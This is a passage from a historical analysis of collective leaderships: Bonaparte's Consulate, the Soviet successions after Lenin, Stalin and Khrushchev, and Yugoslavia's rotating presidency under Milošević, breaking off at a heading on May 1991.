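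The First Consul alone promulgated laws. He appointed and dismissed ministers, ambassadors, military officers, local officials and the members of the Council of State, which drafted the bills. On other government business, the second and third consuls had only a "consultative voice". They signed a register to show they were present and could write down their opinions, after which the First Consul's decision was enough. His salary was 500,000 francs a year and theirs was 150,000. The constitution named Bonaparte as First Consul, the lawyer Cambacérès as second, and Lebrun, a former member of the Ancients, as third. The executive still had three members, but one could decide alone, so collective leadership had already ended.

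Sieyès and Ducos moved to the new Senate. Together with Cambacérès and Lebrun, they chose most of its first members, who then chose the rest. The Senate selected the members of the legislature and could annul unconstitutional acts, so Bonaparte's former partners had a real chance to build a check on him. But the Senate could annul only acts that the government or one of the legislative chambers referred to it, and most senators cooperated with him.

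The government put the constitution into force on 25 December 1799 and asked voters to approve it afterwards. Men recorded a yes or no under their own names in public registers. The official result was 3,011,007 in favour and 1,562 against. In the 1970s the historian Claude Langlois checked the local returns and found only about 1.5 million yes votes. Lucien Bonaparte, by then minister of the interior, had officials add roughly 900,000 votes to the departments' totals and about 500,000 for soldiers, whose votes nobody had properly counted. The fraud mainly hid that most eligible men had not voted.

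Critics still had a platform in the Tribunate, a chamber of a hundred members that debated bills before the Legislative Body voted on them without debate. Liberal tribunes such as Benjamin Constant attacked several of Bonaparte's measures, and in the winter of 1801–02 the two chambers rejected the opening part of his civil code. A fifth of their members had to leave that year, but the constitution did not specify how to choose them. Under the Directory, the Directors had drawn lots to decide which of them would leave. Cambacérès suggested that the Senate instead name the members who would stay, and the Senate used this method to purge twenty tribunes, including Constant, and sixty legislators without using soldiers or breaking any explicit rule.

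In March 1802 France made peace with Britain, and Bonaparte's allies proposed a national reward for him. The Senate offered only a further ten-year term. He answered that he would have to consult the people, and the Council of State, whose members he appointed, changed the question to whether he should be consul for life. The Senate announced 3,568,885 votes in favour and 8,374 against. Historians have not found padding on the scale of 1800, so the number of men who voted yes seems to have more than doubled in two years, though the inflated official total for 1800 hides the increase. They may not have voted freely, because the registers were public and the government had closed 60 of the 73 political newspapers in Paris in January 1800.

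A revised constitution that August made all three consuls serve for life. It let Bonaparte nominate the other two and name his own successor, and it halved the Tribunate. On 18 May 1804, after the police had uncovered a royalist plot against him, the Senate made him emperor. Under the act, "the government of the Republic is entrusted to an Emperor", and as Belissa and Bosc note, the Republic's name stayed on coins and official documents until 1806–08. Augustus had also been careful to keep republican language. The other two consuls, Cambacérès and Lebrun, lost their share of power but became high dignitaries of the Empire.

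### Was the Directory doomed?

The argument that the Directory was doomed dates from the night of the coup. Boulay de la Meurthe, a deputy who had helped organise it, made the case to the reassembled Five Hundred in a report that Lombard de Langres reprints. Boulay argued that if a violent majority in the chambers prosecuted the Directors, the Directors could protect themselves only by insurrection. Directors who deserved prosecution could use their influence over the army to escape it in the same way. Lucien Bonaparte told the same session that the constitution produced a political upheaval every year. Both men were justifying what they had just done, but the events of 1797 to 1799 fit their description rather well.

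Bonaparte's supporters later portrayed the Directory as a regime in complete decay, and this view lasted. Even Alphonse Aulard, a republican historian critical of Bonaparte, described the Directory in 1901 as exhausted and undermined by war. Later historians, including Georges Lefebvre and Jacques Godechot, put more weight on the continuity between the Directory and the Consulate. The Directory had, for example, replaced its nearly worthless paper money with coin. Its armies had also won important victories in Switzerland and Holland in the weeks before the coup, and the worst of the military emergency was over by the time Bonaparte reached Paris.

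These successes did not repair the constitution, and another election was due in the spring of 1800. Still, the crises also depended on people's choices. In 1797 Carnot wanted to work with the new majority, but his three colleagues never seriously tried. In 1799 the chambers forced out three Directors without bloodshed. If they could have repeated this peacefully, France might have moved towards a government that answered to its legislature. That seems possible but not very likely, because by then both sides had learned to seek generals' support.

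Even if the Directory was going to fall, one-person rule did not have to follow. Belissa and Bosc disagree with the historian Albert Soboul's view that Bonaparte's personal power was the product of an inevitable development, and they seem to have the better argument. Most of the organisers of Brumaire wanted a stronger executive and fewer elections, but did not intend to hand the state to one man. Bonaparte's position was also insecure at first. In June 1800 he nearly lost the battle of Marengo in Italy, and while Paris waited for news, politicians were already discussing who might replace him.

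## The Soviet leadership after Lenin and after Stalin, 1922–1982

The Soviet Union had three periods of collective leadership. The first began when Lenin fell ill in 1922, and by the end of 1929 Stalin had beaten all his main rivals. The second began when Stalin died in March 1953 and ended in June 1957, when Nikita Khrushchev defeated a majority of his colleagues. The third began in October 1964, when a later set of colleagues removed Khrushchev, and it still existed in a weakened form when Leonid Brezhnev died in November 1982.

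The same few bodies mattered after Lenin and after Stalin. A party congress elected the Central Committee, which had a few dozen members in the early 1920s and more than a hundred by the 1950s. The Central Committee elected the Politburo (called the Presidium from 1952 to 1966), where roughly ten people settled policy, and the Secretariat, which ran the party's staff. The government was formally separate and had its own head, the premier. The Central Committee formally outranked the Politburo, but it usually approved whatever the Politburo proposed.

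### How Stalin beat his colleagues, 1922–29

Many Bolsheviks feared that a general would end their revolution as Bonaparte had ended the French Directory. Leon Trotsky was the obvious suspect because he had built the Red Army and ran it as war commissar. Few people worried about Stalin. *Pravda* announced his appointment as general secretary in a brief notice, which Seventeen Moments in Soviet History reprints in *Appointment of Stalin as General Secretary* (1922). Earlier party secretaries had been modest administrators who filed documents and sent out circulars, according to Boris Souvarine, an early biographer of Stalin. *Revolution and Politics in Russia* quotes Khrushchev telling a party congress in 1956 that 99 percent of those present had known very little about Stalin before 1924.

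The Secretariat assigned thousands of party workers to posts around the country, including the provincial secretaries, who had a good deal of influence over which delegates went to the congress. Lenin saw the danger and in January 1923 dictated a note urging his colleagues to remove Stalin as general secretary. But after Lenin died a year later, Grigory Zinoviev, who led the party in Leningrad, and Lev Kamenev, who led it in Moscow, persuaded the Central Committee to keep Stalin. They wanted his help against Trotsky.

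Trotsky's supporters had called for open debate and for party members to elect their own secretaries. They had considerable backing in the Moscow branches, but only three of the 128 voting delegates at the party conference of January 1924 sided with them. Trotsky gave up the war commissariat a year later without trying to use the army.

Zinoviev and Kamenev turned against Stalin in 1925. By then he had a new ally in Nikolai Bukharin, the main defender of the policy that let peasants sell their grain freely. The congress that December backed Stalin's side by 559 votes to 65. The 65 came almost entirely from Leningrad, where Zinoviev had filled the posts himself. Stalin then sent Sergei Kirov to take over Leningrad. Zinoviev and Kamenev joined forces with Trotsky in 1926. The party had banned factions in 1921, so anyone who organised against the majority was breaking party discipline. By the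 end of 1927 it had expelled all three.

Bukharin broke with Stalin in 1928, when Stalin began taking grain from the peasants by force. He was in the minority on the Politburo and secretly went to see Kamenev, who could no longer do much for him. Bukharin had helped drive out the people who might now have supported him, much as the Roman triumvirs had wrecked the senate that might have protected Lepidus. Bukharin lost his Politburo seat in November 1929.

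### Did appointments give Stalin a loyal following?

Harris searched the Central Committee's archives and found little sign that Stalin used the Secretariat to build a personal following, as Davies and Harris report in *Joseph Stalin*. The Secretariat could barely keep up with filling posts. Historians usually explain Stalin's rise by a "circular flow of power", in which he appointed party secretaries and kept them in their jobs, and they voted for him at congresses in return (Harris 2009, *Stalin as General Secretary*). The Secretariat was useful to him mainly because it told him what officials wanted. Many of them disliked open debate inside the party, which threatened their positions, and he encouraged them to shut it down. This kept his rivals from spreading their ideas.

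Gill (2019), in *Dictators and Leadership*, stays closer to the older view. He attributes Stalin's victories to attractive policies, careful selection of delegates and manipulation of the party machine, but still treats the power to place supporters as central.

Harris seems right that Stalin needed only officials who preferred him to Trotsky in 1924 and to Zinoviev in 1925, not devoted followers. Self-interest was enough to produce that preference, but it could also lead officials to change their minds. Many did become uneasy when the First Five-Year Plan set them impossible targets. By then they had helped close down the debates in which they could have objected, so their unease made little difference.

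Stalin became a dictator gradually, not all at once in 1929. The Politburo's membership hardly changed between December 1930 and February 1934, and Gill finds little evidence that its members feared him in those years. But the Politburo met less and less, and the real discussions moved to Stalin's office, where people could attend only by invitation. In the 1920s, Gill writes, defeat on an issue had not necessarily meant expulsion from the party, let alone death. Stalin abandoned that restraint. His courts had Zinoviev and Kamenev shot in 1936 and Bukharin in 1938, and his agent murdered Trotsky in Mexico in 1940.

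### Dividing Stalin's offices

On the evening of 5 March 1953, while Stalin was still just alive, his lieutenants met to share out his powers. They cut the Presidium from twenty-five members to ten and divided the main posts:

- Georgy Malenkov became premier and remained the senior party secretary.
- Lavrentiy Beria became a first deputy premier and head of an enlarged interior ministry, which now included the secret police.
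- Vyacheslav Molotov, also a first deputy premier, went back to the foreign ministry.
- Nikolai Bulganin became minister of defence, with Marshal Georgy Zhukov as one of his deputies.
- Khrushchev had no government post and was to concentrate on party work.

Malenkov was both premier and chief party secretary for only nine days. His colleagues did not want one man to hold both posts, and on 14 March he gave up his place in the Secretariat. He probably thought he was keeping the better job, since Lenin had led the country as head of government and Stalin had also been premier since 1941. But his departure left Khrushchev as the only member of both the Presidium and the Secretariat, with the most influence over appointments. In September the Central Committee gave Khrushchev the title of First Secretary.

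Dividing the posts of premier and party secretary was a sensible attempt to prevent another Stalin. It failed partly because the leaders who agreed to it compared the posts by prestige. The premier ran the ministries, but the officials who ran the provinces depended on the party secretary for their careers, and many of them sat on the Central Committee.

### The arrest of Beria

Beria was the leader his colleagues feared most in the spring of 1953. He commanded the secret police and its troops, and probably had files on all of them. He was also, unexpectedly, the most active reformer. He released more than a million prisoners from the camps and dropped Stalin's last fabricated case, which was against a group of Kremlin doctors. McColgan, in *Stalin is Dead! Examining the Post-Stalin Succession Crisis*, thinks he looked like the most probable successor. His colleagues had few serious disagreements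 with him over policy, and seem to have moved against him because of what he could do to them.

Khrushchev, Malenkov and Bulganin organised the plot against Beria, although it is still unclear who first suggested it. Beria's own men guarded the Kremlin, so the plotters needed other soldiers and a way to get them inside. Bulganin and Zhukov brought in armed officers led by General Kirill Moskalenko, who commanded Moscow's air defences. Some of them rode in Bulganin's car because the guards did not search it. On 26 June the officers waited near the room where the Presidium was meeting. When Malenkov gave a signal, they came in and arrested Beria. After dark they drove him past the guards to a military prison, while army units moved into Moscow.

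Beria had taken few precautions. According to the Ukrainian news site Babel, he did not regard Malenkov or Khrushchev as serious rivals (*71 years ago the bloody Soviet KGB leader Lavrentiy Beria lost his chance to lead the country*). From his cell he wrote to Malenkov about their ten years as "true Bolshevik friends" (Beria, 1953, *Letter from Beria to Malenkov*). Party rules had played no part in the arrest, and the Central Committee heard about it only afterwards, at a July meeting where speaker after speaker denounced Beria.

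In *Военный фактор во внутриполитической борьбе в СССР в июне 1957 г*, a Russian study of the army's role in these struggles, Abramova (2013) argues that only the armed forces could have counterbalanced Beria's ministry. Beria's arrest therefore set a precedent, and party leaders came to see the army as their main support. The politicians still took credit for the arrest, and Khrushchev's son Sergei told Abramova that his father's favorite story was how he had arrested Beria.

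### Malenkov's resignation

After Beria's removal, no member of the Presidium had a police force of his own. In 1954 the leaders moved the secret police into a new committee, the KGB, and put Ivan Serov in charge. Serov had worked with Khrushchev in Ukraine before the war.

Khrushchev then turned on Malenkov, with the support of Molotov, who disliked Malenkov's emphasis on consumer goods and his warning that a nuclear war could destroy civilisation. Malenkov's part in the "Leningrad affair", a purge of 1949–50, gave Khrushchev a more dangerous charge to use against him. In December 1954 a court sentenced Stalin's former security minister to death for fabricating the affair. In February 1955 Malenkov resigned as premier, in a letter that blamed his own inexperience and the poor state of agriculture. Bulganin replaced him, and Zhukov became minister of defence.

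Malenkov kept his seat on the Presidium and became minister of power stations. Over the next two years Molotov lost the foreign ministry and Lazar Kaganovich, another of Stalin's old lieutenants, moved to a lesser ministry, but both kept their seats. Khrushchev could weaken his rivals by changing their jobs, but he evidently could not yet remove them from the Presidium, which had the power to remove him. By 1957 several of its voting members were resentful.

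Khrushchev gave others reasons to join his opponents. In February 1956 he denounced Stalin's crimes in a secret speech to the party congress, which alarmed those who had signed death lists. In the spring of 1957 he began to abolish most of the economic ministries in Moscow and transfer their work to regional councils. This threatened the jobs of two economic managers on the Presidium, Maksim Saburov and Mikhail Pervukhin. Bulganin and Kliment Voroshilov, the ceremonial head of state, had grown tired of how often he did not consult them.

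### June 1957: the first afternoon

The plotters planned to remove Khrushchev in a single afternoon. According to the encyclopedia entry *Anti-Party Group*, they relied on the custom that the Presidium chose its own leader and the Central Committee approved the choice. On Tuesday 18 June they got Khrushchev to call an unscheduled meeting, supposedly to discuss speeches for Leningrad's 250th anniversary. Two of his supporters, Mikhail Suslov and Aleksei Kirichenko, were away. Zhukov was at an army exercise about 65 kilometres from Moscow, which Bulganin had given him permission to attend a few hours earlier. When the meeting opened, Malenkov proposed that Bulganin take the chair and that they discuss Khrushchev's conduct instead. The proposal passed by six votes to two, with only Anastas Mikoyan siding with Khrushchev.

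Nobody kept minutes of that meeting or of the three days that followed. The best evidence is what people said about it at the Central Committee a week later, but officials altered the transcript. Brezhnev, then a party secretary and a non-voting member of the Presidium, was one of the editors. Brown (2025), in *She Saved Him*, compared the printed transcript with the original shorthand record. In the original, Brezhnev describes Mikoyan whispering to Ekaterina Furtseva, the head of the Moscow party organisation, that the others were plotting something. When Brezhnev asked her what they should do, she answered, "We must get Zhukov." In the printed version, Brezhnev and Furtseva reach this decision together.

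Brezhnev slipped out to telephone Serov and another party secretary. Someone also called Zhukov, who rushed back to Moscow, but it is uncertain who. Sergei Khrushchev credits Furtseva, while Abramova thinks the question has no answer, because the transcript suggests that people on both sides had sent for him. The plotters had flattered Zhukov for some time and apparently hoped he would join them.

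He sided with Khrushchev. Zhukov said that he and others would walk out unless the full Presidium met, and Bulganin agreed to adjourn until the next day. In Sergei Khrushchev's version, the meeting broke up when Furtseva said she had an engagement at six. Bulganin had a diplomatic reception to attend at seven.

Zhukov described a stronger threat in his later account. At the Central Committee in June, he recalled saying that his side would leave and go to the Central Committee. By July, he claimed to have warned the plotters that he would appeal to the people and the army. Abramova compared these versions and concluded that he probably made only the first threat and had no intention of calling on the troops.

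### The Central Committee takes over

With everyone present on Wednesday, the count was seven to four against Khrushchev. But the meeting also included the non-voting members and the party secretaries, nearly all of whom supported him, and his side insisted that everybody speak without a time limit. According to one story, Furtseva spoke for six hours. Zhukov read out documents from the archives about the executions that Molotov, Malenkov and Kaganovich had approved under Stalin.

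The majority never managed to hold a final vote. They next proposed abolishing the post of First Secretary. Zhukov was willing to accept this if Khrushchev became secretary "for general questions", but he later left this compromise out of his memoirs. Meanwhile, Khrushchev's supporters were telephoning Central Committee members across the country. Military and KGB aircraft flew them to Moscow, and Furtseva lobbied those who already lived there.

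On Friday 21 June, a delegation came to the door with a statement from 56 members of the Central Committee, demanding that the Committee decide the matter. Nikolai Ignatov, the party secretary from Gorky, and Marshal Ivan Konev, Zhukov's deputy, led the delegation. The uniforms caused near panic, and one of the plotters shouted that tanks might surround them next. Khrushchev answered that these were Central Committee members, not tanks, and Zhukov protested that tanks could move only on his orders. The majority gave in to the delegation's demand.

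The full Central Committee met from 22 to 29 June. Suslov chaired, and Khrushchev's supporters heckled freely. Speakers treated opposition to Khrushchev as disloyalty to the country. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, said the Americans would have seen the plotters' success as their own victory, according to the UMD Digital Archive's *Transcript of CPSU CC Plenum, Evening* (1957). The Committee expelled four of its members: Malenkov, Molotov, Kaganovich and Dmitri Shepilov, a protégé of Khrushchev's who had changed sides. It also removed Saburov from the Presidium, demoted Pervukhin, and promoted Zhukov, Brezhnev and Furtseva to full membership.

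The decree, reprinted in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Khrushchev Expels the 'Anti-Party Group'* (1957), condemned an "anti-party group" of just three men. Bulganin and Voroshilov kept their seats for the time being, which helped hide that most of the Presidium had opposed Khrushchev. The Committee relied on the 1921 ban on factions, which Stalin's side had also used in the 1920s. The ban did not specify which side in a dispute was the faction, and in practice it was whichever side lost the vote in the larger body.

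### Who saved Khrushchev?

Zhukov and Mikoyan each later claimed to have saved Khrushchev. Brown makes a case for Furtseva. Western newspapers reported within months that she had summoned the Central Committee members, and a 1962 CIA analysis gave much the same account. She and Brezhnev were well placed to summon them, because both sat in the Presidium and the Secretariat and could tell party officials what was happening in the closed meetings. Mikoyan wrote that she lacked authority and that her role was not significant, but he was defending his own claim. She seems to have mattered a great deal on the first afternoon, but the evidence does not establish that she saved Khrushchev, because it consists largely of Brezhnev's testimony and rumours.

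Abramova considers the army the decisive factor, and it is hard to see how Khrushchev could have survived if Zhukov had joined the majority. But he also needed a Central Committee that would support him once it met. He had one because he had spent four years influencing the appointment of the regional secretaries who sat on it. Without Zhukov's planes, the secretaries might have arrived too late. Mikoyan thought a delay of two or three hours could have changed the result.

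The plotters also made the mistake of planning to dismiss Serov, whom they did not trust, only after they had dealt with Khrushchev. For those four days the KGB therefore remained under a man who would lose his job if they won. According to the 1962 CIA report that Brown cites, Serov let the delegation through the Kremlin's security.

### The dismissal of Zhukov

Zhukov lasted four months as a full member of the Presidium. In October 1957, while he was on an official visit to Yugoslavia and Albania, his colleagues arranged his removal. He came home to find that he was no longer minister of defence, and the Central Committee then expelled him from the Presidium and from the Committee itself. His colleagues accused him of weakening the party's control over the army and of building a cult around himself.

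Zhukov's remark about the tanks did him particular harm. Mikoyan complained that tanks would apparently move on the orders of the minister of defence, not the Central Committee. Zhukov's colleagues also held it against him that he had been willing in June to abolish the post of First Secretary. Another likely reason, according to Abramova, is that Zhukov had no part in Stalin's killings and kept bringing them up, while most of the others, including Khrushchev, had something to hide.

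There is little evidence that Zhukov wanted to rule, but he had shown that the minister of defence could decide a contest among the leaders, and that was reason enough for Khrushchev to replace him. Sieyès had used Bonaparte in a similar way in 1799 and lost power within weeks. Khrushchev could remove Zhukov because the party, not Zhukov, controlled the officers' careers, and because other marshals were ready to denounce him. Rodion Malinovsky took over the ministry. In December 1958 Khrushchev also replaced Serov as head of the KGB with Alexander Shelepin, a former head of the party's youth league who was supposed to be equally pliant, according to *Malenkov and the Anti-Party Group*.

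In March 1958 Khrushchev took the premiership from Bulganin. He now held both posts that his colleagues had separated in 1953.

### Why the losers of 1957 lived

Beria was the last Soviet leader of that rank to be killed by his colleagues. A special court tried him and six aides from 18 to 23 December 1953, and all seven were shot as soon as they were sentenced, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Izvestia Relates Last Moments of Stalin's Police Chief*. The men who lost to Khrushchev in 1957 were given jobs instead. Molotov became ambassador to Mongolia, Malenkov ran a power station in Kazakhstan, and Kaganovich managed a potash works in the Urals. Khrushchev later told a party congress that Kaganovich had telephoned him to beg the winners not to treat him as people had been treated under Stalin.

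Kindness probably had little to do with Khrushchev's decision to spare his defeated rivals. He had built his reputation on condemning Stalin for killing loyal communists, and he could hardly start doing the same sixteen months later. Many of the Central Committee members who had saved him had seen their predecessors disappear in 1937 and did not want a First Secretary who could have them shot. He would also have needed the KGB to carry out the killings, and since Beria's fall the leaders had been careful to keep the police under the party's supervision. Beria was an exception because the others believed he could have had them killed if they had let him live.

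Some at the June meeting still wanted harsher treatment. Zhukov at first wanted to let the accused explain themselves and stay in the party, but when they would not repent he called for criminal charges. Khrushchev had Molotov, Malenkov and Kaganovich expelled from the party a few years later, but he didn't put them on trial.

This restraint made it safer to oppose the leader. Under Stalin, a Politburo member who joined a plot risked his life and probably his family's. After 1957 he could expect a provincial job or a pension if the plot failed. It also became safer for a leader to give up power, because he had less to fear from his successors. But the plotters of 1964 couldn't be sure the restraint would hold, and they may not have fully shared it themselves. Vladimir Semichastny, then head of the KGB, claimed many years later that Brezhnev had raised the possibility of killing Khrushchev,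 though no one has confirmed this.

### October 1964

By 1964 Khrushchev had antagonised the officials who had rescued him. In 1961 he introduced a rule that at least a quarter of the Central Committee and the Presidium had to be replaced at each regular election, with higher quotas for lower party bodies. In 1962 he split most regional party organisations into an industrial half and an agricultural half, which meant that many regional secretaries lost control of half their territory's affairs. The Cuban missile crisis ended in a humiliating retreat, and the harvest of 1963 was disastrous.

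Brezhnev and Nikolai Podgorny, both of whom Khrushchev had promoted, spent months preparing to remove him. Having learned from the failed attempt in 1957, they canvassed Central Committee members one at a time and brought in the KGB before they acted. Malinovsky, the minister of defence, agreed to go along. Ignatov, who had led the delegation that saved Khrushchev in 1957, was among those sounding out regional secretaries. In September, Ignatov's bodyguard passed a warning to Khrushchev's son Sergei. Khrushchev asked Mikoyan to look into it and went on holiday to the Black Sea.

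On 12 October Khrushchev's colleagues telephoned and asked him to come back for a discussion of agriculture. Semichastny met him at the airport the next day, having already changed the guards at Khrushchev's house. In the Presidium his colleagues accused him one after another of rudeness, reckless reorganisations and ignoring the collective. Only Mikoyan suggested that he might stay on as premier. Khrushchev gave in overnight. On 14 October the Central Committee heard a report from Suslov and accepted Khrushchev's "request" to retire without debating it. He received a pension, a house and a car. He reportedly told Mikoyan that no one could have dreamed of asking Stalin to retire, and that his own contribution was to end this fear.

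Khrushchev appealed from the Presidium to the Central Committee in 1957, and his successors learned from this that the Committee's support could decide who led the party. He could not make the same appeal in 1964 because they had already secured that support.

### Two posts, two men

The meeting that removed Khrushchev also resolved that one person should not again be both First Secretary and premier. Brezhnev took the party post and Alexei Kosygin became premier. For a few years they looked like equals, and Western newspapers wrote of the "Brezhnev–Kosygin" leadership. Kosygin ran the economy and at first handled much of the diplomacy.

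The leaders of 1953 had tried much the same division, and Khrushchev had undone it in five years. This time it lasted until Brezhnev's death, perhaps because the Central Committee had explicitly adopted it, so any attempt to combine the posts would have been an obvious breach. The two posts were still unequal, because Brezhnev, as party secretary, had the advantage in appointments. Kosygin lost ground when officials opposed his economic reform of 1965. Officials became still more suspicious of reform after the Prague Spring of 1968, and from then on Brezhnev clearly ranked first.

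### How far Brezhnev went

Brezhnev removed his rivals slowly, mostly by giving them other jobs. Podgorny, who had overseen party appointments, became the ceremonial head of state in 1965. Shelepin, who had a following in the KGB and the youth league, was probably the most serious threat. In 1967 Brezhnev replaced Shelepin's friend Semichastny with Yuri Andropov as head of the KGB and appointed two of his own associates as deputies. Later that year he moved Shelepin to the trade unions, though Shelepin kept his Politburo seat until 1975.

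In 1973 two of Brezhnev's critics left the Politburo, and Andropov, Gromyko and the minister of defence, Andrei Grechko, joined it. Adding the heads of the police, the foreign ministry and the army strengthened Brezhnev's position, but it also gave his colleagues a direct share in controlling force. In 1977 he pushed Podgorny out and became head of state himself. The resolution of 1964 did not cover that office, so he could take it without breaking the resolution. When Kosygin retired in 1980, Brezhnev's old associate Nikolai Tikhonov became premier. The posts of party leader and premier were still separate, but Brezhnev's side now held both.

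Brezhnev never dominated the leadership as Stalin had, or even as Khrushchev had. Foreign officials noticed that when they made him an unexpected proposal, he wanted to consult the Politburo before answering. He also dropped the turnover rule that had made Khrushchev unpopular. Most senior officials then kept their posts for as long as they were able to work, and some stayed on after they no longer could, so they had little reason to remove him. Nobody seems to have tried in the late 1970s, which makes it difficult to tell whether they still could have.

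Brezhnev's illness makes the answer even harder to find. From the mid-1970s he could work only a few hours a day, and a small group of colleagues handled much of the business. Andropov, Gromyko and Grechko's successor, Dmitry Ustinov, were the main advocates of invading Afghanistan in December 1979, and Brezhnev approved the decision. When Brezhnev died, his colleagues chose Andropov to succeed him rather than Konstantin Chernenko, the man closest to him, an aide he had brought into the Politburo.

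## Yugoslavia: the eight-member presidency and Milošević, 1980–1991

When Josip Broz Tito died in May 1980, after ruling Yugoslavia for 35 years, his powers passed to a presidency in which each of the country's six republics and two provinces had a seat. Slobodan Milošević, the leader of Serbia, never sat on it, but between 1988 and 1991 he gained control of half its votes. The presidency then stopped working, and the country broke up rather than coming under one man's rule. Milošević dominated Serbia and had considerable influence in Montenegro, while the other four republics became independent states.

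### Eight seats and a rotating chair

Yugoslavia's republics were Serbia, Croatia, Slovenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Macedonia and Montenegro. The two provinces, Vojvodina and Kosovo, belonged to Serbia but largely governed themselves. Under the 1974 constitution (Wikisource, *Constitution of Yugoslavia (1974)*), the assembly of each republic or province elected one member of the presidency by secret ballot for five years and could dismiss him. The head of the League of Communists, the only legal party, held a ninth seat until 1988.

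The chair passed to a different member every year. Tito had been exempt because the constitution allowed parliament to elect him president for an unlimited term. After his death, the chairman commanded the army only on the presidency's behalf. Only the presidency as a whole could order troops into action in peacetime or appoint and dismiss generals. The presidency could delegate some command duties to the defence minister, who answered to it.

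These rules dealt with several dangers that had ruined earlier shared leaderships. No member had his own legions, as the Roman triumvirs did, and none could purge his colleagues, as Stalin did. But each member needed support at home to keep his seat, so anyone who took over a provincial assembly could also take over its seat in the presidency without the other members' consent.

The rotation also had a weakness, because the members still had to elect the person whose turn it was on the schedule. This vote was a formality for eleven years.

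### How Milošević gained influence over four seats

Milošević defeated his rivals in the Serbian party leadership in 1987. His supporters then brought down officials elsewhere by organising mass rallies about the grievances of Serbs in Kosovo, where most people were Albanian. Vojvodina's leaders resigned in October 1988 after a crowd besieged them in Novi Sad, and Montenegro's resigned in January 1989. In Kosovo, the party removed its leading Albanian officials in November 1988. In March 1989, with police and tanks in the streets, the provincial assembly accepted amendments that gave Serbia control over Kosovo's police and courts.

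The members' five-year terms ended in May 1989, so the new leaderships could fill the seats within months. Serbia sent Borisav Jović, one of Milošević's closest associates. Jović's published diary describes more than a hundred meetings with Milošević, according to *Borisav Jović*, a summary of his evidence by the UN war crimes tribunal in The Hague (ICTY). He told the ICTY (2003) that Milošević had never given him an order he disagreed with. If that had happened, Jović said, he would have withdrawn or Milošević "would have had me replaced".

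Milošević had less control over the others. In the spring of 1990 Kosovo's member, Riza Sapunxhiu, voted with the members from Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Macedonia to pardon Yugoslavia's political prisoners, many of them Albanians. That summer Serbia dissolved Kosovo's assembly and took over its powers, which gave Milošević a way to remove Sapunxhiu.

### What four votes could do

Milošević's side held four of the eight votes, enough to block any decision that needed a majority, including the election of the chairman. Passing such a decision took five votes, and certain military decisions took six. The other four members could block his side in the same way.

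Four members could also prevent a meeting by staying away, because the presidency needed five to meet. Abolishing the party's seat in 1988 had made obstruction easier. In a body of nine, the other five members could have met and decided without Serbia's four, if they all agreed.

### March 1991: the army asks for emergency powers

By early 1991 Slovenia and Croatia had elected non-communist governments. Slovenes had voted for independence in a plebiscite, and Slovenia had stopped sending conscripts to the federal army. Croatia was building up its own armed forces, and its police were clashing with armed Serbs. The defence minister, General Veljko Kadijević, wanted to intervene. Jović, who chaired the presidency that year, wanted it to authorise intervention.

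On 9 March large opposition demonstrations in Belgrade alarmed the Serbian government. Janez Drnovšek, Slovenia's member, recalls in *Escape from Hell* that he was having dinner with friends when someone telephoned from Belgrade for his vote on using the army. He and Croatia's member, Stipe Mesić, voted no. The other members agreed to it, and the army moved onto the streets that evening.

Three days later Jović called the members to a joint session with the general staff at two hours' notice. A bus was to take them to a military command post. Drnovšek thought this might be the start of a coup and stayed in Ljubljana. At the meeting Kadijević asked for a nationwide state of emergency, the suspension of laws that conflicted with federal ones, a partial mobilisation and the disarming of illegal units. He also promised a new constitution and multiparty elections within six months.

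Most members would not accept a state of emergency. Even Montenegro's member, Nenad Bućin, said his republic had authorised him only to announce that one was possible. The members then voted on a milder text, which would have raised the army's combat readiness and allowed mobilisation without an emergency. According to Jović's diary, as presented at Milošević's trial (ICTY, 2006), Jović, Bućin, Sapunxhiu and Jugoslav Kostić, the member for Vojvodina, voted in favour. Mesić, Vasil Tupurkovski of Macedonia and Bogić Bogićević of Bosnia voted against. The text failed because the four seats Milošević had worked to gain provided only four of the five votes needed.

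Bogićević could have supplied the fifth vote. He was a Bosnian Serb, and many Serbs later called him a traitor. He told Drnovšek that people had threatened several times to kill his family. But Bosnia had elected him and only Bosnia could dismiss him, so Milošević could not remove him through Serbia's parliament.

The next day, according to Jović's diary, Kadijević told him and Milošević that the army would stage a coup whatever the presidency decided. Kadijević still wanted the presidency to vote yes, because that would give the army cover for the first 48 hours of mobilisation. If it voted no, it might meet again and dismiss the generals. Kadijević evidently thought the presidency's legal authority still mattered to his officers, or at least that it could cause him trouble.

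On 14 March Drnovšek attended and Sapunxhiu changed sides, so the army's proposals lost by five votes to three. Sapunxhiu had two sons in the army. The members met again on 15 March, with the same result.

Some people remember the vote as a four–four tie. Branko Kostić, who replaced Bućin that spring and was not at the March meetings, described a tie to the ICTY but then accepted that Jović was probably right about five to three. The confusion may come from 12 March, when Drnovšek was absent but had announced that he voted no. The prosecutor knew of no formal record, but the evidence for five to three is good because Jović and Drnovšek, who were opponents, give the same figures, and the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported them at the time.

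### The resignations and the removal of Sapunxhiu

Jović resigned on the evening of 15 March, and so did Bućin and Jugoslav Kostić. Jović had already told the other members that the supreme command could no longer function, because some military decisions needed six votes and only five members would be left. Drnovšek replied that Jović was free to resign but could not dissolve the presidency on his own.

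The five remaining members met the next day with Mesić, the vice-chairman, presiding. Drnovšek was afraid to go to Belgrade, but the meeting would have lacked a quorum without him. Milošević said on television that Serbia would not recognise any decision the presidency made, and he asked Serbia's parliament to dismiss Sapunxhiu. Meanwhile, the Los Angeles Times reported that the generals had shut themselves away and that the presidency did not hear from its high command for three days.

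On 18 March Serbia's parliament removed Sapunxhiu by 207 votes to 9, according to the Los Angeles Times. It also rejected Jović's resignation, so he returned to the chair. Under the 1974 constitution only Kosovo's assembly could dismiss Kosovo's member, but Serbia claimed that assembly's powers and gave the seat to Sejdo Bajramović. Drnovšek describes him as a puppet of the Serbian regime. The federal parliament objected that Bajramović did not represent Kosovo and delayed confirming the new members until May. From then on, Milošević could rely on four votes much more confidently than in March.

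The army did not act on its own, and Drnovšek could only guess why. He thought Kadijević could not bring himself to decide, that American pressure had played a part, and that Jović's return had removed the excuse of a power vacuum. The federal prime minister, Ante Marković, told him that Kadijević had flown to Moscow during those days to consult the Soviet defence minister.

The generals and Milošević also wanted different things. According to the historian Marko Attila Hoare, Kadijević preferred a coup against the federal government and the leaders of Slovenia and Croatia, to restore a centralised Yugoslavia. Serbia's leaders were moving towards letting Slovenia and part of Croatia leave while keeping the territory where Serbs lived. A military government might have been as much a problem for Milošević as for his opponents, which may be one reason he didn't push harder for it.

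### May 1991: Mesić's turn

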